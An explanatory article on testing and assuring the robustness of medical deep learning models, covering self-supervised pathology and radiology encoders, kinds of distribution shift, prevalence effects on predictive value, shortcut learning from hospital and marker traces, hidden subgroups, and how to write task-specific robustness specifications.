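# Testing and Assuring the Robustness of Deep Learning Models in Medicine and Biomedical Research

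## What these models are, and what it means for one to be robust

Deep learning is a form of machine learning that uses examples to train a network of simple numerical units, stacked in layers, to do a task. In medicine and biomedical research, the examples are X-rays, slides of stained tissue, hospital records or measurements of single cells, and the tasks range from finding a tumour to predicting how a cell will respond to a drug. Some of these models are now in clinical products. In September 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a program that helps radiologists find lung nodules, collapsed lungs and other abnormalities on chest X-rays. *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* (Hall, 2026) reports that the developer, DeepHealth, calls it one of the first such programs built from a foundation model. A foundation model is a large model that developers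 train on broad, mostly unlabelled data and then adapt to many tasks.

A model can score very well on data from the hospitals that supplied its training examples and much worse on data from a nearby hospital. A model's robustness is the degree to which its performance holds under a stated set of changes to its inputs or setting. Assurance means establishing, with evidence others can check, that a system is good enough for a particular use. This requires knowing what is inside the model and exactly what can change around it.

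### How an encoder learns without labels

Many of the newer models have two parts. An encoder turns the input, such as an image of tissue, into a list of numbers, and a much smaller component turns that list into an answer. One such encoder is Virchow, which is used in pathology. *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection* (Vorontsov, Bozkurt and colleagues, 2024) describes its training on about 1.5 million slides from some 120,000 patients at one New York hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. A scanned slide has billions of pixels, too many to feed to a network whole, so the researchers cut the slides into tiles of roughly 224 by 224 pixels and trained Virchow on two billion of these tiles, without labels.

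In place of labels, the training method uses agreement between different views of the same tile. It runs two networks of identical design, the "student" and the "teacher". *Deep Learning From Routine Histology Improves Risk Stratification for Biochemical Recurrence* (2026) gives the recipe for a smaller prostate encoder that uses an earlier version of the method. From each tile the software cuts two large crops, 224 pixels a side, and eight small ones, 96 pixels a side, with random alterations. The teacher receives only the large crops; the student receives all ten. Each network converts a crop into a probability distribution over K categories that have no meaning in advance, and training adjusts the student to make this quantity small:

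−Σ p_teacher(k) · log p_student(k), summed over the K categories

For a given teacher output, the sum is smallest when the student's distribution matches that output. Training therefore pushes the student to produce, from a fragment of a gland, the same output that the teacher produces from the larger region. The teacher's parameters are a slowly moving average of the student's earlier ones. DINOv2, the version used to train Virchow, also hides some patches of the image from the student and trains it to match the teacher's output for those patches.

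This is one of several label-free methods. *Foundation Models in Cancer Pathology* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) also describes contrastive learning, which trains the network to represent related images similarly and unrelated ones differently, and masked image modelling, in which the network fills in missing parts of a picture. None of these methods requires pathologists to label millions of tiles. But Zhang and colleagues doubt that this has yet reduced the labelling burden in clinics, because performance on a particular diagnosis still tends to improve with more labelled cases.

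### From a list of numbers to a tumour detector

The encoder's output is called the representation, or embedding. *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026) writes it as z = f(x), where x is the input and f is the trained function. For a Virchow tile, z has 2,560 entries: 1,280 from a summary of the whole tile and 1,280 from an average over the 256 small patches into which the network divides it. The entries are not labeled with features such as "size of nucleus", but together they carry a good deal of biological information. When Vorontsov and colleagues looked for the main direction of variation within two images of colon cancer, that direction picked out the malignant cells.

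To get a tumour detector, a developer can leave the encoder frozen, meaning that its parameters no longer change, and fit a linear probe on top:

p(tumour) = σ(w · z + b), with σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

The probe multiplies each of the 2,560 numbers by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. Only the weights and the constant, 2,561 values in all, need to be fitted to labelled examples, because the encoder's 632 million parameters are already fixed. Because the probe is simple, its score also indicates how clearly the representation separates tumour from normal tissue.

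Vorontsov and colleagues did this with a public collection of lymph-node tiles. They fitted the probe on 335,996 tiles from three hospitals, used a fourth hospital to choose the best version, and tested on 85,054 tiles from a fifth. They consider the result strong performance on unfamiliar data, which is encouraging, but the test covered only one new hospital. Diagnosing a whole specimen takes a further step because the label applies to the specimen rather than to individual tiles, so they trained a second network, an aggregator, to combine the tile representations. It reached an AUC of 0.95 across 16 cancer types. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen cancer case above a randomly chosen benign one, so guessing would give 0.5.

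Developers often keep encoders frozen because labelled medical datasets are small and a large network would overfit them, as *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025) explains. In *Beyond Classification*, for example, Banerjee (2026) kept six pathology encoders frozen when using them to find dividing cells. This matters for testing because hospital tools built on the same frozen encoder share any flaws in its representation. Such flaws are a concern in pathology because current embeddings can be used to identify with high accuracy which medical centre a slide came from, according to evidence cited in *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026).

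### The other kinds of data

Models outside pathology use the same arrangement. In radiology, the input is an X-ray, a CT or MRI scan, or a mammogram. Patient records supply diagnosis codes, laboratory values and prescriptions in chronological order. Language models read, and increasingly write, clinical text such as discharge summaries, radiology reports and doctors' notes. Protein models take a sequence of amino acids. *Decoding pathology* names one of these, AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure, as a prominent medical example of a foundation model.

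Single-cell data look the least like a picture. They start as a table of counts, with one row per cell and one column for each of perhaps tens of thousands of genes. Each count records how many RNA molecules of that gene the experiment detected in that cell. An encoder commonly compresses each row to about 50 numbers. The case for large models is weaker here than in pathology. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues cite several recent studies in which single-cell foundation models often failed to beat much simpler methods.

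### What can change

A distribution shift is any difference between the data a model was developed on and the data it is used on. If X is the input and Y the label, the joint distribution P(X, Y) changes. This definition is too broad to be useful, so *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) divides shifts by their cause. It adds a third variable, Z, for the patient's real anatomy, which the image records imperfectly. The table follows this scheme, with a row for time.

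| Kind of shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition shift | How anatomy becomes an image, P(X given Z) | A model developed on 3-tesla research MRI runs on a hospital's 1.5-tesla scanner |
| Population shift | The patients themselves, P(Z) | A model developed mostly on older people's brains meets younger ones |
| Prevalence shift | How common the disease is, P(Y) | A tool from a specialist clinic moves to general screening |
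| Annotation shift (a change in what the label means) | The label for the same image, P(Y given X) | Two hospitals grade the same tumour on different scales |
| Drift | Any of these, over time | A hospital alters its diagnosis codes after the model is in place |

Castro and colleagues also list manifestation shift, in which the same disease looks different in the anatomy. Drift can combine several causes. *Research progress of artificial intelligence in the early screening, diagnosis, precise treatment* notes that after 2020, radiologists might label as COVID-19 certain hazy patches on chest X-rays that would earlier have counted as bacterial pneumonia. A new disease had appeared, and the correct label for similar-looking images had changed with it. Outside imaging, *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* lists changes in coding conventions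 for patient records and in sequencing platforms for genomics as causes of drift.

A real move between hospitals rarely involves only one kind of shift. Moffett, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, tested a mammography model from Duke University at Emory University and considered every kind of shift on the Castro list. Emory's patients were younger. All of Emory's images came from one manufacturer's machines, while four-fifths of Duke's test images came from another's. Malignant masses appeared in 36 of 78 test images at Duke and 27 of 103 at Emory. The AUC for classifying the edge of a mass fell from 0.95 to 0.63. But one radiologist had labelled all the Duke images and several had labelled Emory's, on a question where experts often disagree, so differences in labelling may explain some of that fall. The AUC for malignancy,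 which a biopsy settles, fell from 0.84 to 0.74, but with so few images the confidence intervals overlapped.

The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that lightly adjusting the output probabilities can often correct a prevalence shift but can badly damage a model whose real problem is a new scanner. Harmonising the images helps with a new scanner but not with a prevalence shift. For annotation shift, Castro and colleagues see no clear solution other than recalibrating the labels or partly redoing them.

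### One model, two prevalences

Prevalence shift is the easiest kind of shift to work through by hand. Suppose a model flags tuberculosis on chest X-rays with a sensitivity of 90%, meaning it flags 90 of every 100 people who have the disease, and a specificity of 90%, meaning it clears 90 of every 100 who do not. The model moves from a chest clinic where 20% of patients have tuberculosis to a screening programme where 2% do.

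| Per 1,000 people | Clinic (20%) | Screening (2%) |
|---|---|---|
| Have the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Have it, and the model flags them | 180 | 18 |
| Do not have it, but the model flags them | 80 | 98 |
| Share of flagged people who have it | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 16% |

The bottom row is the positive predictive value, the number a doctor wants when a patient tests positive. It drops from about 69% in the clinic to about 16% in the screening programme, although the model has not changed. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity / (1 − specificity), here 0.9 / 0.1 = 9, so the odds go from 1:4 to 9:4 in the clinic and from 1:49 to 9:49 in the screening programme.

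Common summary scores are unreliable when prevalence differs. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is 90% in both places only because sensitivity and specificity happen to be equal. A rule that cleared everybody in the screening programme would be 98% accurate. The F1 score, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value, falls from 0.78 to 0.26. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) found that accuracy and F1 were among the most frequently used measures in comparisons of medical image classifiers, and called for recalibration after every prevalence shift.

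The calculation assumes that disease is equally obvious in both places, which is often untrue. *Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* warns that vendors' datasets may contain more cases of obvious disease than a routine screening population, which inflates reported performance. Sensitivity would then fall as well, and the 16% figure would be too high.

### Accuracy, robustness, calibration and safety

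People use these four words loosely, and a model can have one of the properties without the others.

A model's accuracy, in the broad sense of how often it is right, depends on the dataset used to test it. *A General-Purpose Self-Supervised Model for Computational Pathology* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2023) compared a new encoder, UNI, with an earlier one, REMEDIS, at telling subtypes of kidney cancer apart. On slides from the same public archive that had supplied the training cases, the REMEDIS-based classifier had the higher balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class), 97.3% to 94.7%. On slides from elsewhere, its balanced accuracy fell to 79.0%, while UNI's was 96.3%. REMEDIS had been trained without labels on almost all of that archive, which probably inflated its 97.3%, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. That inflation explains part of the fall, but not the 17-point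 gap between the encoders on the outside slides. The internal test would have favoured REMEDIS, even though it performed much worse on those slides.

Robustness is always relative to some kind of change. Balendran, Beji and colleagues (2025) reviewed 274 studies in *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* and found eight different meanings of the term, including robustness to noisy inputs, missing data, wrong labels, new populations and deliberate attacks. A model can be robust in one of these senses but not in another, so calling it robust means very little until someone writes a robustness specification listing the changes it should withstand.

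Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the patients given a 70% risk by a model, about 70% should have the disease. A model can rank patients perfectly and still give everyone a risk that is twice as high as it should be. In the tuberculosis example, the ranking is unaffected but the calibration fails, because a predicted risk of 69% that was correct in the clinic should be 16% in the screening programme. If the programme knows its own prevalence and nothing else has changed, it can correct the predictions by multiplying their odds by 4/49, which is the odds of disease in the programme divided by the odds in the clinic.

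Safety depends on the whole workflow in which people use the model. Vorontsov and colleagues had a pathologist review the Virchow-based detector's errors, and 45% of the missed cancers were on slides with only small spots of tumour. A detector that made exactly those errors on every scanner and in every hospital would be robust. It might be quite safe for putting suspicious slides at the top of a pathologist's pile, if the pathologist still read the whole pile carefully. It would be less safe for deciding which slides nobody needs to read, because the patients with the smallest tumours would wrongly be given the all-clear. Even the first use is vulnerable to automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's output over other evidence, which *Guidance on selecting and evaluating AI auto-segmentation systems in clinical radiotherapy* lists among the main biases to watch for. A pathologist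 who has learned to trust the ordering may read the bottom of the pile too quickly.

Assurance involves more than testing. A test produces a result, such as an AUC at a fifth hospital. Assurance connects such results to a claim about use, for instance that a detector may be used to sort slides at a particular hospital, with two specified scanners and a pathologist reading every case. Safety engineers call the written argument for such a claim a safety case. The claim needs evidence about the scanners, the local patients, the probabilities the detector displays and how pathologists respond to them, and it holds only while those conditions do. If the hospital replaces a scanner, someone has to decide whether the old evidence still applies.

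## Why models fail when the data change

Training adjusts a network's parameters until its outputs fit the examples. Any image feature that correlates with the label improves the fit, whether it is a shadow on the lung or the style of the metal "L" that a technician places in the corner. A model that relies on the marker can then fail at a hospital that uses different ones. Many failures arise this way. Others come from chance differences between training runs, or go unnoticed because a good average score hides poor performance in one group of patients.

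### How a shortcut earns a good score

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the development data but has no stable link to the disease. Suppose two hospitals, A and B, each supply 1,000 chest X-rays to train a pneumonia detector. At A, 90% of the patients have pneumonia, and at B, 10% do. The hospitals also process their images slightly differently. A model could classify the images by these processing differences alone, labelling every image from A positive and every image from B negative.

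| Correct answers | Development data | Data where site and disease are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A (all called positive) | 900 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Hospital B (all called negative) | 900 of 1,000 | 500 of 1,000 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 50% |

The last column assumes that half of the patients are ill, but any prevalence p gives the same result if both hospitals share it, because the model is right for a share p of patients at A and 1 − p at B. Testing the model on held-out development images would not expose the problem. Those images come from the same two hospitals in the same proportions, so the model scores 90% on them too.

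Training can favour the shortcut even when the disease is visible. If 80% of patients with pneumonia had a certain sign in the lungs and 80% of other patients lacked it, a model that used only this sign would be right 80% of the time anywhere. In the development data, however, the odds of pneumonia for a patient from hospital A are 9:1. The absence of the sign divides these odds by 4, leaving 9:4, or a 69% chance of disease. The model that best fits these data therefore bases its prediction on the hospital whenever the hospital and the sign point to different diagnoses. It scores 90% in development and 50% afterwards, so a developer who chose between the two models by their internal scores would pick the worse one.

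Researchers at Dartmouth Health trained models that appeared to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate refried beans. The models relied on shortcuts such as the X-ray machine's model and location, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists other shortcuts, including surgical ink on photographs of skin, the maker of an MRI scanner, and patients' sex and race, which Alzheimer's classifiers exploit.

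### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Something close to the two-hospital example has happened. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai, 1.2% from the NIH and 1.0% from Indiana. The researchers trained the same network design on NIH data, Mount Sinai data or both, and kept the Indiana data for external validation. The table gives the AUCs.

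| Training data | New patients from the training hospitals | Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model that Zech and colleagues trained on pooled data scored 0.931 on patients from Mount Sinai and NIH combined. Tested on each hospital separately, it scored 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH, about the same as the models trained on one hospital. The higher combined score came mostly from ranking Mount Sinai's patients above NIH's. A rule that ignored the images and ranked patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861.

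To isolate the cause, the researchers then built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. All five had an overall pneumonia rate of 5% and differed only in how the cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the training hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
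| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set gave the lowest internal score and the highest external one. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, so each figure in the last column has an uncertainty of about ±0.09, but the pattern is what the shortcut explanation predicts.

The hospital was also easy to recognise. A network that Zech and colleagues trained to recognise it got the hospital right for all but 14 of 30,450 NIH and Mount Sinai images. When they divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty, so cropping out the corner markers would not have hidden it. Using images from only one hospital would not have fully solved the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network separated portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department without error.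 The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the pneumonia rate was 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

### COVID-19 and the corner marker

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported accurate COVID-19 detectors for chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive images from one source and their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources also distinguished positive images from negative ones. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector using 408 positive images collected from scientific publications and websites, and negative images from the NIH archive. The detector did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

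The team checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks showed it too. Images in journals may show unusually obvious disease, so the team also tried counting a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted evidence of COVID-19 in it, but the gap remained.

They then exchanged the left–right markers of a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative X-ray. The model's odds of COVID-19 fell about 280-fold for the positive image and rose about a million-fold for the negative one (changes of −5.63 and +13.85 in the natural logarithm of the odds). In another patient's image, moving the shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These are single images chosen as illustrations, but they show the model using the shortcut, which a fall in performance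 at a new hospital can only suggest.

Models trained on the Spanish data still did well on internal tests and badly on the other dataset, even though the positives and negatives came from the same region and research team. DeGrave and colleagues also found that some possible shortcuts, including the patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam, were recognisable in both datasets. A model that relies on such a shortcut can score well at another hospital, so a good score on external data does not prove that a model bases its predictions on the lungs.

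### Equal scores, different models

If the sign in the lungs and the hospital are equally good guides, each right for 90% of the development patients, a model that uses the lungs and a model that uses the hospital get the same score. The data do not determine which model training will produce, and the outcome may depend on the random numbers that set the network's starting parameters. D'Amour and colleagues called this underspecification in 2020 and found it in medical imaging and in predictions from patient records, among other fields. They argued that models with equal test scores can behave very differently once the data shift.

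In *Feature-level Site Leakage Reduction*, Bouaziz and Chebouba (2026) report figures that fit this description, although they do not use the term. They trained one version of a chest X-ray encoder three times, changing only the random seed, and added the same kind of pneumonia classifier each time. On the collection that had supplied the classifier's training labels, the AUC averaged 0.59 with a standard deviation of 0.015. On a second collection, it averaged 0.72 with a standard deviation of 0.096. With three runs, these standard deviations imply that the highest and lowest AUCs differed by at most about 0.04 on the first collection and by at least 0.16 on the second. The example is weak because an AUC of 0.59 is not far above guessing and the first test had only 27 pneumonia cases. Still, it shows that the spread of scores on one collection can be a poor guide to the spread on another.

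A hospital usually buys a single model, but the result of one training run is hard to interpret because the same training instructions can produce a range of models. Physics World reports that the COVID-19 team created and audited hundreds of slightly different models for this reason.

### Patients hidden inside the average

A test score averages over patients, and those who matter most for a particular use may be a minority. Pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube visible on X-rays. Many of the images labelled "pneumothorax" in public archives show patients who had already been diagnosed and treated.

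Oakden-Rayner and colleagues, who call this kind of failure hidden stratification, tested a network trained on the NIH archive. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, cite the result: an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Pedersen and colleagues also count 2,665 pneumothorax images in the test portion of the archive, of which 1,692 show a drain. If both AUCs compare the pneumothorax cases with the same negative images, the overall AUC is their average weighted by the number of cases:

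0.63 × 0.940 + 0.37 × 0.770 ≈ 0.88

A developer could publish the figure of 0.88 in good faith, but an emergency department needs the tool for patients who do not have a drain yet, and for them the figure is 0.77.

The weak subgroup here results from a shortcut, but a model can also do badly on a subgroup because its disease is harder to see. *Frozen Foundation-Model Embeddings Discard Small-Lesion Signal in Chest Radiography* (2026) evaluates five frozen foundation models and reports a loss of small-lesion signal. If an encoder discards information about a small lesion, no classifier built on its representation can recover it, and an average performance score dominated by larger lesions will barely reflect the loss.

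### Why training without labels keeps the technical traces

An encoder trained without diagnoses can still learn shortcuts. Although it has no diagnosis to predict from the hospital, technical traces in the data help it meet its label-free training objective.

Bouaziz and Chebouba, for example, used contrastive learning to train an encoder on batches of 128 X-rays, half from the NIH and half from CheXpert, a Stanford archive. The software made two altered views of each X-ray, 256 in all, and trained the encoder to place each view close to its partner and far from the rest. An encoder with no information about the images would have to guess each view's partner from the other 255. If it learned only to tell the two archives apart, it could narrow the choice to the 127 other views from the same archive. The training loss would then fall from ln 255, about 5.54, to ln 127, about 4.84, without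 the encoder learning anything about lungs.

The random alterations can prevent this only if they scramble the trace. Here they were crops and small rotations, which leave contrast and compression largely unchanged. The student–teacher method used for pathology encoders has the same weakness, because two crops of one tile share a stain and scanner. After training, a linear probe on Bouaziz and Chebouba's frozen encoder identified the right archive for 98.9% of images, against 50% by guessing. The traces were almost as easy to detect before this training, when the network had been trained only on everyday photographs. Training without labels did not create the traces, but it did not penalize the encoder for keeping them.

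In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) studied what such encoders respond to. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from the people around it. The journal version, *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), has the same main finding. The researchers fitted a COVID-19 classifier to the representations of PubMedCLIP, an encoder already trained to match medical images with their captions. The classifier's balanced accuracy was 88.6%. It classified every NIH image correctly, but among images from the more varied online collection, it gave false alarms for 40% of the patients without COVID-19, or about 10 of 25.

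Kauffmann and colleagues traced the similarity between pairs of representations back to regions of the two images. Two COVID-positive X-rays had similar representations largely because both had writing on them. Writing helps an encoder match images to captions, so training on that task strengthens the encoder's response to writing. In tests on ordinary photographs, the general-purpose model CLIP, which also learned from captions, matched garbage trucks by a logo in the corner, while two encoders trained on crops of images matched them by the truck. But in photographs of fish, the crop-trained encoders responded to the people. Kauffmann and colleagues conclude that the training objective contributes more to these errors than the data do. If so, training on a larger archive of images will not fix the errors.

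### What newer radiology encoders still carry

The pneumonia and COVID-19 studies used older networks trained on labels, but recent work suggests that newer encoders have the same problem. The 98.9% result on chest X-rays is one example. *Site effects persist in MRI foundation models* (Navarro, Aja-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) reports site effects in BrainIAC, a brain MRI encoder. *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?* found that the hospital signatures mentioned earlier remain in pathology encoders even after software has evened out the slides' stain colours.

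Chest drains also still affect how well models detect pneumothorax. In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) tested six models trained to match X-rays with text. Five detected pneumothorax better when the patients had drains, by 0.09 to 0.30 on an adjusted precision–recall score. The sixth performed close to chance on most diseases. Pedersen and colleagues fitted linear probes to the frozen image encoder of one of the six, MedCLIP, and found a much smaller gap, with an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without. This is only mildly reassuring, because software labelled the drains in patients without pneumothorax and marked almost half of those patients as having a drain. When the researchers looked at five images that the software had marked as drain-free, three contained a drain.

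A model's internal representations can also encode demographic traits. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to the frozen CheXzero model in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*. The probes identified female patients with an AUC of 0.92, patients aged 18 to 40 with 0.94, and Black patients with 0.78. Three experienced radiologists who viewed the same 480 X-rays did little better than chance at identifying race.

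Sourget and colleagues point out that an encoder can contain information that a diagnosis never uses, so a model's errors are more telling evidence. In Yang and colleagues' tests, CheXzero wrongly declared women, younger adults and Black patients healthy more often than other patients. Among women, the rate of this error differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. On a set of 666 X-rays, the model's gaps between groups were larger than the radiologists'. Sourget and colleagues tested six models, including CheXzero, and found clear gaps by age but smaller ones by sex and race.

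The choice of measure may explain part of this disagreement. Yang and colleagues counted errors, while Sourget and colleagues mainly used ranking measures such as AUC. If a model gives every young woman a somewhat lower risk score, the ranking among young women and their AUC stay the same, but more of them fall below the threshold for a positive result. Yang and colleagues' data fit this account, since the groups most often misclassified as healthy were also the least often misclassified as ill. This pattern is consistent with a model that uses age or sex as a clue to disease, but does not prove that the model does so. None of these studies changed only the demographic signal and measured the effect on the output, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the corner marker.

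### Why more data may not help

In the two-hospital example, ten times as many X-rays from A and B would still be 90% positive at A and 10% positive at B. The model would estimate the 9:1 odds for hospital A more precisely, but it would still be using the hospital as evidence of disease. Zech and colleagues trained models on five datasets of 20,000 patients each, and the models' performance in Indiana depended on how the cases were distributed. If one source supplies all the positives and another all the negatives, as in the COVID-19 datasets, even an infinite number of images would not separate the disease from the source.

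Adding data that break the association between hospital and diagnosis helps. With 800 more healthy patients from A and 800 more pneumonia patients from B, each hospital would have 900 of each, and the hospital would no longer predict the diagnosis. A million more images in the original proportions would leave the association intact. The 1,600 added images would remove only that one shortcut, however, and the developer would have to know about it.

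Careful selection of a dataset can matter more than its size. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to detect particular shortcuts in COVID-19 datasets. The networks could predict the diagnosis from image sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an open collection assembled by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals.

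Adding hospitals to the training data can still help a model detect disease, even if the model also learns to tell where its images came from. In Zech and colleagues' study, the model trained on pooled data had the highest AUC in Indiana, although the uncertainty was large. Bouaziz and Chebouba's label-free training on two archives raised the AUC on their second pneumonia collection from 0.67 to 0.78, even though the archive could still be identified almost perfectly from the encoder's output.

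### When using context is legitimate

Doctors use context all the time. They expect more pneumonia on a ward than in a routine check-up, and they read a brain scan with the patient's age in mind. A model that also uses context is not necessarily taking a shortcut.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, separate two uses of context with a small calculation. Let S be +1 for a patient with the disease and −1 for one without, and let B be +1 or −1 for a background factor such as older or younger age. A measurement D depends on both:

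D = S + B + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5

Suppose a study enrols people so that B matches S for 90% of them, for example by recruiting older patients with Alzheimer's disease and younger people without it. A rule that diagnoses from age alone is wrong for 10% of this group, but for 90% of the people in a study that enrols in the opposite pattern. A different rule subtracts the effect of age, B, from the measurement, D, and diagnoses from the sign of the result. The result is S plus noise, so this rule fails only when the noise exceeds two standard deviations in the wrong direction, which happens for 2.3% of people in both studies. This rule also uses age, but it does so to interpret the measurement, and the relationship between age and the measurement is the same in both studies.

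Age or location can also be legitimate evidence, because some diseases are more common in some groups. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that removing this evidence has a drawback. In the earlier tuberculosis example, the local prevalence belonged in the calculation, and it was a separate number that a hospital could check and replace. A prevalence that a network has learned from a scanner's noise pattern is much harder to correct, and a doctor who then adjusts for the patient's background will count the prevalence twice.

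A model that performs consistently across hospitals may still be of little clinical use. Zech and colleagues give the example of a model that detects pneumothorax by relying on chest drains. It might work in every hospital, because doctors everywhere treat pneumothorax with drains, but the drain appears after someone has made the diagnosis. Portable X-rays raise a similar problem, since staff often use them when a patient is too ill to travel to the radiology department. A model that assigns a higher risk of pneumonia to portable images may be right more often, but its prediction partly reflects the staff's existing judgement of how ill the patient is.

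## Writing down what the system must withstand

A robustness specification lists the changes a system must withstand in one task and the performance it must keep. Writing one means deciding, for example, whether a pneumonia model may treat a portable X-ray as a sign of serious illness, which depends on what doctors will do with the model's answer. Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, propose writing a specification for each task and building the tests from it. Someone has to make these decisions before testing starts, because a team that has already seen its results can end up choosing tests and thresholds that its model happens to pass.

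Developers mostly have to write these lists themselves. The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 but had still not finalised it in October 2026, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). Xian and colleagues say the EU's AI Act and the main US framework are not detailed enough to guide testing in a particular medical application.

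### What developers have tested so far

Xian and colleagues looked at the published evidence for more than 50 biomedical foundation models.

| Evidence of robustness | Share of models |
|---|---|
| None | 31.4% |
| Similar performance on several datasets | 33.3% |
| Data from external sites | 9.8% |
| Shifted data | 5.9% |
| Synthetic data | 3.9% |

The percentages fit a total of 51 models, so the last row would represent two models. Some models had more than one kind of test.

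Similar performance on several datasets is weak evidence because, as Xian and colleagues point out, nobody generally knows how the datasets are related. A model may score 0.90 on three collections that differ only in trivial ways. In *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025) report that one public collection of brain MRI scans combines three sources, two of which lack detailed records of where the images came from. A hospital with an unusual scanner cannot tell from a good score on this collection whether the model has ever been given images from such a scanner. Two differences between datasets can also cancel out, for instance if one has noisier images but more obvious disease. The datasets can also share a shortcut, as DeGrave and colleagues found with the direction of the X-ray beam.

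Reporting has improved in pathology since the survey. HealthCapital's *A benchmark for trustworthy clinical AI* describes new models whose developers publish scores on PathoROB, a robustness benchmark, alongside accuracy. For medical imaging as a whole, the evidence still comes largely from public benchmarks and past patients' records, according to AlphaGalileo's *Medical imaging foundation models face the clinical reality test* (2026).

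### From the intended use to a list of changes

A specification starts with who will use the system, for what decision, and who will check the answer. In August 2026 the FDA published a nonbinding discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests grading each device on two scales: how independently it acts and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives an example from the paper, in which a device that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat without supervision ranks below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke without supervision. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) explains that the user also matters, because patients are less able than clinicians to notice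 a mistake.

The specification should also state the exact configuration, including the prompt, because testing a model in one configuration can mislead a hospital about how it behaves in another. Cheng and colleagues gave badly degraded MRI scans to one version of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The model flagged about 63% of them as poor quality when the prompt allowed a free answer, but about 5% when the prompt restricted the answer to a category such as "diseased" or "normal".

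The next step is to list the foreseeable changes. The kinds of shift described earlier are a reasonable start, and Balendran and colleagues add missing data, wrong labels and deliberate attacks in their review. They also note that people in different roles see different problems. Patients encounter problems that arise during data collection, developers see how results vary between training runs, and clinicians see how a model behaves in a new setting. A list written only by developers will probably have gaps.

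Xian and colleagues discuss three areas in which tests already exist or would be feasible:

- **Knowledge.** The tester swaps one drug or disease name for another, or adds false patient history, and checks whether the model goes wrong.
- **Population.** The tester compares the best- and worst-served groups of patients, including groups that the data do not label.
- **Uncertainty.** The tester rephrases the question, or leaves out something essential. A model that receives a chest X-ray and a question about a knee injury should point out the mismatch.

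If several models work together, each may need its own specification, because one model's error can become another's input.

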